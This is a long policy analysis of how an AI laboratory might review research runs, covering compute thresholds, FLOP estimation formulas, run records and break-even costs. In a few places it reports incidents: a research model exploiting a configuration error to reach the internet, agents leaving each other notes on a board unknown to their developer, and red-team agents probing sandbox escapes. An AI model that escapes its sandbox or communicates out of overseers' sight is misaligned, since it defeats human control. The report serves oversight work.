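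OpenAI instead lets many runs share an approval. Its Control Room system, announced in November 2026, gives each research job an ID and checks whether the job may continue each time it requests model output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research workload in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. This requirement is broader than the September rule for frontier reinforcement learning. If one safety case covers a hundred similar runs, reviewers receive one request instead of a hundred, and each new run waits only for a software check. Control Room can also cause delays, because a failure blocks all research inference until the service recovers.

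### The evidence from software

Software companies have long faced a similar choice about how to approve changes to the programs they run. *Streamlining change approval*, from DORA, the research program behind the State of DevOps surveys of software organizations, reports that in DORA's 2019 research, approval by people outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board, was associated with slower delivery. The research found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. The data also supported the idea that heavy review can backfire, because teams that wait a long time for approval release larger batches of changes less often, and large batches do more damage when they go wrong. Machine learning researchers might similarly pack several questions into one large run to avoid asking for approval twice.

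The 2018 book *Accelerate* had already linked outside approval to slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, and found no correlation with the failure rate. Team Topologies' article *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes that passage, along with a study in which change boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed. Some boards had not rejected a single change in 2019. That looks like rubber-stamping, although it could also mean that the prospect of review kept bad changes from reaching the board.

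These findings deserve less weight than people often give them. They are correlations between people's survey answers about approval and about results in their own organizations. Companies with fragile systems or strict regulators are more likely to have review boards, so a board could do some good and still show no correlation with failures. The failures are also mostly bad releases, which a team can often reverse within hours, so the surveys can't show whether outside review prevents rare disasters.

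DORA recommends that a colleague check each change during development, alongside automated tests, and that teams flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. It also lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake. This amounts to a tiered scheme whose lowest tier is peer review rather than no review. DORA also found that teams perform better when they clearly understand the approval process. This favors a numerical threshold, since a researcher can tell in advance whether a run exceeds it.

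### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 to examine its safeguards all at once. After the Hugging Face attack in July, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and ended 11 days later on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Together the pauses lasted 25 days, about a third of the time between July 20, when OpenAI first restricted its training systems, and October 1, although they did not cover exactly the same work.

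OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research", but OpenAI has not published a figure. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that outside experts estimated the compute for investigating the hack at $4 million to $15 million, which excludes the delay and the engineering work. OpenAI also acknowledges that its new standards "slow the pace of model releases".

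Too little review earlier may have caused some of this delay. Before July, OpenAI monitored what it considered its highest-risk workloads, mainly internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, but not every run that used tools. According to Forlini, the agents had spent months leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI didn't know about. OpenAI might have found the board sooner if it had watched the lower tier more closely.

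However, a reviewer reading plans would probably have missed much of what OpenAI learned during the September pause. The company had teams of agents try to escape from its own research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Testing before deployment can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that such tests had not caught.

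### When review saves time

Review slows every run that would have gone well and saves time when it stops one that would have failed. Its net effect on speed depends on how often runs fail, how much time each failure wastes and how many failures a reviewer can spot. Some evidence suggests that early checks catch a fair share. According to The Next Web, a retrospective analysis found that a check before release would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The analysis favors review, since it counts the bugs caught but not the time lost to false alarms.

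Review can pay for itself in saved compute only if the run is large enough. Suppose a reviewer's day costs the invented laboratory $2,000, so a review that takes two reviewer-days costs $4,000. A run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $220,000, so its review pays for itself if it has more than a 1.8% chance of preventing a total loss. To cover the cost of reviewing the 200 largest runs, reviewers would need to save four runs of that size. A run of 10^21 FLOP costs about $2,000, half as much as its review, so saved compute alone can never cover the cost of reviewing it.

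The case for reviewing run B therefore depends on the harm the run might do. If an escape by a small run led to a $10 million investigation, which is within the range Forlini's experts gave, a $4,000 review would be worthwhile if it had a better than 1 in 2,500 chance of preventing the escape. Reviewing all 20,000 of the smallest runs would cost $80 million a quarter and would have to prevent eight such incidents each quarter to break even.

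## How well does training compute predict the risk of an experiment?

A compute threshold prevents harm only if the runs above it are the dangerous ones, so compute has to predict risk. Training with more compute tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Researchers have measured the first relationship many times, but the support for the second is mostly argument.

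### From compute to capability

The first link depends on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of training runs of different sizes. They relate training compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the training method stays the same, and the model and its data grow in step with the compute, loss falls smoothly, by roughly the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute. Each further gain therefore takes far more compute than the last. Laboratories use scaling laws to forecast the loss of a large run from a few small ones.

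Useful or dangerous abilities improve less regularly than loss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that small versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, but that scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. The article replies that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones people care about, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Under either explanation, a reviewer can't tell from a good forecast of loss when a model will start to succeed at a particular task.

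Averaged over many tasks, capability follows compute more closely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each built with one training recipe, capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

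Here k measures how much additional compute raises a model's score, and b reflects the quality of the training method. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score. For comparison, GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The estimate comes from only twelve models from one company, and k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across model families.

GPT-4.5 fits this pattern. According to tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, it used ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4 and performed at least as well as a trend fitted to eight Llama 3 models would predict. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 0.49 above GPT-4, slightly more than the 0.39 expected from compute alone.

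However, laboratories' training recipes vary. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among those of ten major developers. The developer, the release date and the particular model accounted for the rest.

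The same study gives a much higher figure, 80% to 90%, for the best-scoring models, and people are likely to quote it in favor of thresholds. Compute accounted for 77% of the leading model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end, while the leading model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Over a range that wide, compute is bound to matter more than anything else, but a laboratory usually has to compare models that are much closer together in compute.

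The spread in efficiency within companies is more relevant here. Mertens and colleagues found that, after adjusting for developer and release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. In their regression, ten times the compute raises a model's score from 30% to about 49%, and a 41-fold difference in efficiency raises it to about 60%. The invented laboratory's bands each span a factor of 100 in compute, so differences between recipes could offset most of a band's width.

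Compute may be better at predicting the most a model could do than at predicting what it does. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for thousands of models that developers had adapted from base models. They used the base model's pre-training compute to estimate a ceiling that 98% of the scores should fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, this ceiling was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems. On four of the six tests, the share of later models' scores that fell below a ceiling fitted to older models was within two percentage points of the 98% target. The ceiling in mathematics kept rising over time.

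This is some of the best evidence for compute as a filter, but the curve did only modestly better than a flat line that ignored compute. When applied to later models, the curve missed its target share by 2.2 percentage points on average, and the flat line missed by 3.6.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The clearest recent exception is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about half a year after its GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train, although the exact figures are uncertain.

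Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI changed where it spent the compute. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. New reinforcement learning methods for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors and did not have time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

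The formula above gives a rough estimate of how much the method contributed. GPT-5 scores 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to gain that much by scaling alone. The slopes of the individual LLaMA families give estimates from 16 to about 100 times. Part of the difference in scores comes from how the models run, since GPT-5's score is for a setting in which it reasons at length before it answers. Training compute doesn't include the compute used for that reasoning.

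GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, by Epoch's estimate, but that estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 in total once its experiments are included. Epoch also expected the exception to be temporary, because post-training would soon be large enough to make up most of the training compute. Even so, a laboratory that had set its review threshold just below GPT-4.5's compute could have let a stronger model through, with no reason to notice until someone tested the model.

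A single total also doesn't show what kind of capability a model has. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch's capabilities index, 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In software engineering, Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher, 167 to 164. A reviewer worried about cyberattacks might care more about the software engineering scores than the overall ones.

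### From capability to harm

No scaling law relates a model's capability to its risk. Heim and Koessler describe risk as highly contextual because it depends on how many people are willing and able to misuse AI, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with attacks and accidents. Greater capability can reduce some risks, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes. They conclude that nobody has the data to determine whether that benefit outweighs the danger of relying on models more heavily.

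Hooker (2024) gives a simpler example in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Suppose two models take the same FLOP to train, but only one is trained to refuse harmful requests. Both fall on the same side of any compute threshold, although the model without refusal training is much riskier to release. She also points out that people rarely use a model on its own. Search tools, other models and surrounding software can make a system far more capable than the model at its center.

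Risk also depends on who has access to the model, which training compute doesn't measure. A model that only a few employees can query exposes the company to their mistakes and misconduct. If the company opens the same model to the public, anyone can try to misuse it, but the company can still monitor requests and withdraw the model. If it publishes the parameters, other people can remove the safeguards and the company can't take the model back.

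These examples are mostly about the risk of releasing a model, which differs from the risk of running an experiment. During a run, the danger comes from what the model can reach. It may use any tools, credentials or internet access it has in ways its developers did not intend. Neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the incident behind OpenAI's September pause required a public release. Theft is another danger, since someone who steals the parameters gets the model without its safeguards. Heim and Koessler suggest that developers use their compute estimates to decide which training runs need strong protection against theft.

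An experiment can be risky to run but carry little release risk, or the reverse. A team might train a model by reinforcement learning, study how it cheats and then delete it. That experiment carries no release risk, but it could do damage while it is running. Another team might teach a weak model to write convincing scam messages, with no tools and no network access. Almost nothing can go wrong during that run, but the model would be harmful if released. A laboratory has to settle questions about running an experiment before it starts, but it can postpone questions about release because the model has to pass another review first.

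### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue for compute largely on practical grounds. Regulators need a measure that works early, and a developer can easily estimate a model's compute before training starts from its design and the amount of training data. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. For a given method, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model, but could lower a benchmark score without making the model much less able. Outsiders can also check compute, since a cloud provider can see how much a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

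Other fields use rough measures in the same way. The European Union's Digital Services Act classes online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large", and only those platforms must assess their systemic risks. The number of users is a reasonable way to decide which platforms to examine, though it doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

Heim and Koessler call compute only a first filter because it predicts risk through three imperfect correlations: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They would therefore attach only light requirements to it.

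Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article on a site that covers AI policy, also argues that if a government measured dangerous abilities directly instead of using compute, every new model would need expensive tests, including thousands of models that obviously pose no such danger. Startups could not afford these tests, though large companies could.

### Hooker's objections and the replies

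Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changing too fast, for a fixed compute threshold to work. She points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the typical daily best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Much of the improvement came from better data, fine-tuning and distillation, which add little or no training compute.

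These examples are weaker evidence against compute as a predictor of risk than they look, because they compare models by their number of parameters. Compute also depends on how much text a model trains on, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. The GPT-5 comparison, which appeared after she wrote, supports her point better because it concerns training compute itself.

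Her second objection is that researchers can't predict which abilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws forecast loss well, but results on actual tasks are often erratic, and the laws are often based on fewer than 100 models. Regulators also need forecasts several orders of magnitude ahead, where small errors grow. She acknowledges that some abilities are more predictable and cites code generation, which has followed a fairly regular curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute.

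*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted several formulas to benchmark results from smaller runs and used them to predict the results of larger ones. A simple power law was the most reliable, and its average error stayed low wherever the cutoff between smaller and larger runs was set. The stable ceilings that Zhang and colleagues found support the same conclusion. But both results are about ordinary benchmarks. A safety reviewer would want to predict when a model will be able to break out of a sandbox, which is much harder than predicting a mathematics score a year ahead.

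Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. The US order and the EU Act used them mainly to trigger notification, testing and security measures, which can be justified even if some models above the threshold are harmless. This answers the complaint that thresholds catch safe models, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, because a model that the first filter misses may get no further review.

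To address that problem, Transformer suggests counting reinforcement learning compute or adding a clause to cover any model as capable as those above the threshold, though it calls the second option "a bit of a fudge". Its own example from 2024 shows the difficulty. It proposed a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people expected GPT-5 to need, but GPT-5 used less than expected, so a threshold near the top of that range would have missed it.

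The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hooker would keep compute as one component of a risk index, along with measures of performance, and examine the top 5% to 10% of models each year. Heim and Koessler also want capability tests, but as a second step. They differ mainly on whether compute alone should decide which models get a first look. Heim and Koessler's argument is stronger before a model exists, when nobody can test its performance, and Hooker's is stronger afterwards.

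### Runs inside one laboratory

Most research at a leading laboratory starts from an existing model, but nearly all the evidence for compute as a predictor comes from comparing whole models by their pre-training compute. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, partly because scaling laws describe performance as a function of it and they see no empirical basis for adding other compute. Their evidence therefore doesn't support a review scheme that counts the FLOP of a fine-tuning run.

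Run A and run B, which both use 10^21 FLOP, show the difference. Run A trains a new architecture from scratch, so scaling laws apply to it at least roughly. The laboratory's strongest model took at least 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 times as much. On the average slope from Ho and colleagues, run A's model should score about 1.5 lower than that model, or 1.5 times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The slope comes from other architectures and may not hold over so wide a range, but the new architecture would need to be thousands of times more efficient to close the gap. Mertens and colleagues found one reduction of that size, about 8,000-fold, in the compute needed to reach a modest score on their test, but it took about two years and the work of many developers. Run A's model is almost certainly weak, though the run could still matter a great deal if its result shows the laboratory how to build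 a much better large model.

We can infer almost nothing about run B from the same 10^21 FLOP, because the model is already highly capable before the run starts. If the formula treated run B's compute as more pre-training, it would predict a gain of less than 0.0001 points. The real gain could be much larger or zero, depending on what the model learns from the tasks. The danger during the run would be about the same with a tenth of the compute.

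| Run | Compute of the run | Largest model it builds on | What the run's own compute predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: new architecture | 10^21 FLOP | None | A weak model, unless the architecture is extraordinary |
| B: reinforcement learning | 10^21 FLOP | Strongest model, 10^25 FLOP or more | Very little |
| C: familiar pre-training | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | None | A model well below the strongest |
| D: distillation | 10^22 FLOP | Strongest model, as teacher | An uncertain minimum |

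Run C shows the opposite error. Its compute is a fair guide to its capability, but the laboratory already has a model that was trained with at least 33 times as much. If run C's model has no special training data, it adds little to the dangers the laboratory already manages. A regulator might still be interested in it, because the same run could produce the most capable model a smaller company has ever built.

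Inside a laboratory, researchers can still estimate a run's compute before it starts, and the cluster's records can confirm it afterwards. But compute thresholds are easier to get around there. A company that trains a model from scratch with less compute gets a worse model, whereas a researcher who starts from a stronger base model can use less compute and get a better one.

Transformer's argument about cost is weaker here too. Testing every checkpoint for dangerous abilities would be expensive, but the laboratory has already tested its main models, and a researcher can name the base model on a form in a few seconds. Hooker's percentile rule would be harder to adopt. Reviewing the top 5% of the invented laboratory's 22,000 quarterly runs would require 1,100 reviews, and its reviewers can finish 300 a quarter.

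A laboratory could therefore keep a FLOP threshold for runs that train a model from scratch and sort other runs first by their base model. The base model's compute could sort them at first, since Zhang and colleagues found that it predicts the ceiling for models adapted from it. Test results would be better where they exist, since compute would put GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in the wrong order.

Even a reviewer who knows the base model can judge only part of the risk of running an experiment. Run B would have the same FLOP count and base model in a sealed sandbox as on a machine with a live internet connection, so the reviewer would also need to know which tools and networks the model can reach.

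## How is the compute of a run estimated and recorded?

Sorting runs by FLOP requires an estimate for each run before it starts. A researcher can calculate this by multiplying the speed of the chips by the time they will run, or by multiplying the model's size by the amount of text it will process. The European Commission (2025) gives a formula for each method in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models.

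### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

A run's compute is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilization, the share of that peak the chips reach on average. If the number of chips changes during the run, the researcher applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

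Suppose the invented laboratory trains run C on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for ten days, or 864,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and utilization is 35%:

1,024 × 864,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.35 ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Utilization is the hardest of the four numbers to know in advance. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35%, while the Commission uses 50% in its examples. Raising utilization from 15% to 50% raises the estimate for run C from 1.3 × 10^23 to 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Cluster software commonly uses "utilization" for a different figure, the share of time in which a chip was doing any work. A chip can be busy all the time and still reach only a third of its peak, so a researcher who put 100% into the formula would nearly triple run C's compute.

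### Estimating from the model

The second formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. If the model sees the same text several times, each pass counts. Run C trains 70 billion parameters on 0.7 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (7 × 10^11) ≈ 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The 6 is the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which makes a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, the software works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. This takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass, so it adds four operations. One calculation carries the error back from each layer to the layer before it, and the other finds how much each parameter contributed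 to the error. The software changes the parameters only once per large batch of tokens, so that step adds almost nothing.

The two estimates for run C are within about 4% of each other, but only because 35% happened to be a good guess for utilization. After a run, the laboratory can use both methods to calculate the utilization it achieved, which improves the next estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, lists agreement between the two methods as one way to check the figure a company declares.

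In the Commission's worked examples, a language model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while one with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 because it trained on 3.3 trillion tokens rather than 36 trillion.

### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The factor of 6 assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks (experts), so P should be the number of parameters active for each token. If run C's model had 70 billion parameters but used only 10 billion for each token, the run would take about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. A researcher who entered the full 70 billion would get an estimate seven times too high and send the run to review unnecessarily.

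The formula also leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. That compute grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. Suppose run C's model has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers, as Meta's Llama models of that size do. The omitted compute would add about 8% to the formula's total if the model trains on stretches of 8,192 tokens, and about 120% if it trains on stretches of 131,072.

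The Commission's guidelines allow the shortcut when a model has many more parameters than one-twelfth of the tokens in its context. This looks like a mistake, because the 2020 paper on scaling laws that the guidelines cite for the formula compares the context with the model's width, which is 8,192 in this example. Under the Commission's wording, a model with a billion parameters would pass with any context a developer might plausibly use.

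A simpler problem is that a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Most large training runs mainly use 16-bit numbers, but some use 8-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak speed is about twice as high. The European Commission tells providers to count every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision, so Run C would have the same FLOP count in either format, although it might finish in half the time with 8-bit numbers. The hardware method gives the right answer only if the researcher uses the peak speed for the run's format. Heim and Koessler count operations of every type, including arithmetic on whole numbers, in case training moves away from floating-point formats.

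### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at each task take compute too, and the laboratory may use only some of them to update the model. The Commission's annex has no formula for this, but the operation counts above lead to one:

C ≈ P × (2G + 6T)

G is the number of tokens the model processes while making its attempts, including text it reads from tools. T is the number of tokens in the attempts used for updates, counted again each time the software reuses them. If another model scores the attempts, its forward passes add two operations per parameter for every token it processes.

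Run B shows how this works. Suppose the laboratory's strongest model has 200 billion active parameters. The run gives it 5,000 tasks and 25 attempts at each, and an attempt averages 5,000 tokens, which makes 625 million tokens in all. If every attempt goes into one update, G and T are both 625 million:

(2 × 10^11) × (2 + 6) × (6.25 × 10^8) = 10^21 FLOP

Generating the attempts takes a quarter of this total. If the laboratory trains on only the best five attempts at each task, the total falls to 4 × 10^20 FLOP, and generation makes up more than 60% of it. A log that covers only the updates would then miss most of the run's compute.

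The hardware method is less reliable for reinforcement learning. A chip that generates text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its utilization is usually far lower than in training. If utilization is 5% for generation and 35% for updates, Run B, with all attempts used, takes about 2,000 chip-hours, 1,400 of them for generation. A researcher who applied 35% to the whole run would get 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 2.5 times the correct figure. Laboratories may also run generation and updates as separate jobs on separate machines, in which case no single job's record contains the total. Token counts are the better basis for reinforcement learning, as long as the software also records the discarded attempts.

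### What belongs in the total

These formulas give the compute of one run, but laws mostly set thresholds for the whole model. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there was no agreed standard for a model's training compute when the article appeared, and published estimates usually covered only the final pre-training run. Heim and Koessler prefer to count only that run, partly because many developers fine-tune the same model, often outside the company that made it, and each would have to calculate a new total. This is less of a problem inside a laboratory, where software can add up the runs.

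The European Commission defines a model's compute differently for two thresholds. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, a company counts compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which as a general rule means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The cumulative total must include the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text or other material produced by a model, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because all of them were needed to find those ten. If a developer merges the parameters of several models or starts from an existing one, the training compute of those models counts too.

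The Commission does not count compute used for evaluations or for failed experiments that contribute only lessons for the researchers. It also excludes compute used to train the teacher in a distillation or a separate model that scores attempts in reinforcement learning.

The Commission doesn't count forward-pass calculations that are repeated to save memory. Some training software discards intermediate results from the forward pass and calculates them again for the backward pass. If it repeats the entire forward pass, the chips do eight operations per parameter instead of six, and a measurement of the chips' operations would include the extra two. The guidelines allow a reported figure to be wrong by up to 30%, and this difference alone can account for 25 percentage points of that.

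California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has a shorter definition of training compute, which adds the compute of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or failed runs, so developers have to decide whether to count them.

The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, propose a much broader rule. A developer would trace every computation that could have changed the model's output, including preparing data and training any teacher model, and would stop only where a person made a significant change to the input. Trials that people chose to discard would not count.

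Excluding failed runs makes sense for a regulator, since customers never use a model that its developer discarded. It doesn't work for review before launch, because nobody knows yet which runs will fail, and a run can do damage before it fails. A laboratory should use the full planned compute for review and decide separately what compute counts toward the model's total.

### Runs B and D under each rule

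Run D distills the strongest model into a small one. Suppose the small model has 8 billion parameters, starts from random weights and trains on 200 billion tokens that the strongest model generates. Training it takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^11), or about 10^22 FLOP. The strongest model uses two operations per token for each of its 200 billion active parameters, so generating the tokens takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP, about eight times as much as training on them.

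| Counting rule | Run B | Run D |
|---|---|---|
| The run's own training | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| EU, for the 10^25 threshold | More than 10^25 | 9 × 10^22 |
| California | More than 10^25 | 10^22 |
| Keep the Future Human | More than 10^25 | More than 10^25 |

Run B's total is high under the last three rules because they count the base model's training. Run D's total does not include the teacher's training, because the Commission excludes it and California's definition covers changes to an earlier model, which distillation into a new model arguably is not. The EU figure for run D depends on how much of the generated data the laboratory discarded. If it kept only half of the teacher's output, the total would rise to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. With a review threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a laboratory would then review run D if it used the EU's method, but not if it counted only the student's training.

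The Commission might still treat run D's model as part of the strongest model. Under its guidelines, whatever the same company develops from a large pre-training run belongs to that run's model. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make the boundaries hard to draw, but don't specify whether a student trained from scratch is a new model.

When another company modifies a model, the guidelines make it responsible for the modified model only if its changes use more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The European Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below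 the limit.

An outside company that did run B on a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would use about 1/3,300 of the compute needed to reach that limit. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, had a fixed limit. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted as a separate covered model. Either limit would be a poor trigger for internal review, because almost no fine-tuning run would reach it.

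### The records a laboratory needs

The software that assigns machines to jobs, the scheduler, already records who started a job, which chips it used and for how long. That is enough for a rough estimate from the hardware, but the scheduler doesn't necessarily know which model the job loaded or how many tokens it processed. The training software has to supply those. A useful record would contain roughly the following:

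| Item | Before launch | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Run, experiment and author | All the jobs that made up the run |
| Base model | Exact version | Versions the run produced |
| Tokens | Planned number | Number processed, including discarded attempts |
| Hardware | Chips, hours and expected utilization | Chip-hours and achieved utilization |
| Synthetic data | Which model wrote it and the compute it took | Any data added during the run |
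| Compute | Estimate, method and likely error | Measured total |

The European Commission expects companies to document the assumptions, method and uncertainty behind their compute estimates. Companies that must notify the Commission report the estimate to two significant figures. For internal review, recording the link to the base model matters at least as much as estimating compute precisely. A 30% error changes run B's figure slightly, but without the link nobody would know that the run involves the strongest model.

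When a job loads a model, software should automatically record the link between them, because researchers in a hurry will leave a form blank. The software can then find a model's cumulative compute by following the links back and adding the compute of each earlier run once. If a researcher merges two fine-tuned versions of a base model that took 10^25 FLOP, adding the two versions' totals would count the base twice and give more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

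Links also reveal totals that nobody planned. Suppose a team finishes run C and likes the result, so it continues training in four more runs of 6 × 10^22 FLOP each. None of the four reaches 10^23, but together they add 2.4 × 10^23, nearly as much as run C itself. (Some researchers might split work like this on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

### When a run exceeds its estimate

Underestimates matter most for review. If runs can use 30% more compute than estimated, a run estimated at 8 × 10^22 FLOP could use 1.04 × 10^23. A laboratory with a review threshold of 10^23 FLOP could allow for this by reviewing any run estimated above about 7.7 × 10^22. That would catch ordinary estimation errors in advance, but not a researcher's decision halfway through to keep training because the model is still improving.

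EU rules require a company to estimate a model's cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. The rules don't stop a run that exceeds its estimate, but if the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the company must track actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's life so that it can notify the Commission in time if the total reaches that threshold.

A laboratory that wants approval before a run crosses its internal threshold can have the scheduler or training software save the model's state and pause the run when it reaches the threshold. Researchers can resume the run later without losing work, but the chips may stand idle in the meantime. At $2 per chip-hour, two idle days on 1,024 chips cost about $98,000.

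An earlier warning avoids most of that cost, but the right moment depends on how fast the run uses compute:

warning point = threshold − (compute per day × days needed for review)

Run C's hardware does about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP per day. If a review takes two days, the warning for a run on that hardware has to come at about 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 39% of the run's allowance. A warning at 80% would leave about 16 hours. On a single server with eight of the same chips, a warning at 99.5% would leave two days.

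## Where should the thresholds sit?

A laboratory that can estimate the compute of its runs still has to decide how much compute should trigger a review. In principle, the threshold belongs at the run size where the harm that review prevents starts to exceed the burden it imposes. A short formula can express this, although nobody knows several of its inputs.

### The break-even formula

It is worth reviewing a class of runs when:

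p × H × e > c + w

Here p is the chance that a run causes harm if nobody reviews it, H is the size of that harm in dollars, and e is the share of the harm that review prevents. The reviewers' time costs c, and the delay costs w. (H stood for chip speed in an earlier formula, and k, which appears below, for the slope of a capability trend.)

A compute threshold makes sense only if the left side grows with compute. Suppose the chance of harm rises as a power of the run's compute, C:

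p = k × C^a

The constant k sets the general level of risk, and the exponent a sets how steeply risk rises with compute. Ten times the compute makes harm ten times as likely if a is 1, and about three times as likely if a is 0.5. The formula holds only while p stays below 1.

At the break-even point, k × C^a × H × e = c + w. Solving for C gives:

C = ((c + w) / (k × H × e))^(1/a)

Runs above this size are worth reviewing, and smaller ones aren't.

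As a approaches zero, C^a approaches 1 for every run, so a ten-minute test and a month of pre-training have nearly the same chance of causing harm, and compute doesn't help choose which runs to review. The laboratory should review everything if k × H × e exceeds c + w, and nothing otherwise.

### A worked case

Suppose a review in the invented laboratory costs $4,000 in reviewers' time, as before, and $6,000 in delay. An incident costs $10 million and review prevents half of them. A review is then worth its $10,000 if the run has more than a 0.2% chance of causing an incident. Suppose also that a run of 10^25 FLOP has a 2% chance. The break-even run is a tenth as risky, and how much smaller it is depends on a:

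| Exponent a | Compute ratio for a tenfold drop in risk | Break-even compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10^24 FLOP |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10^23 FLOP |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 10^21 FLOP |
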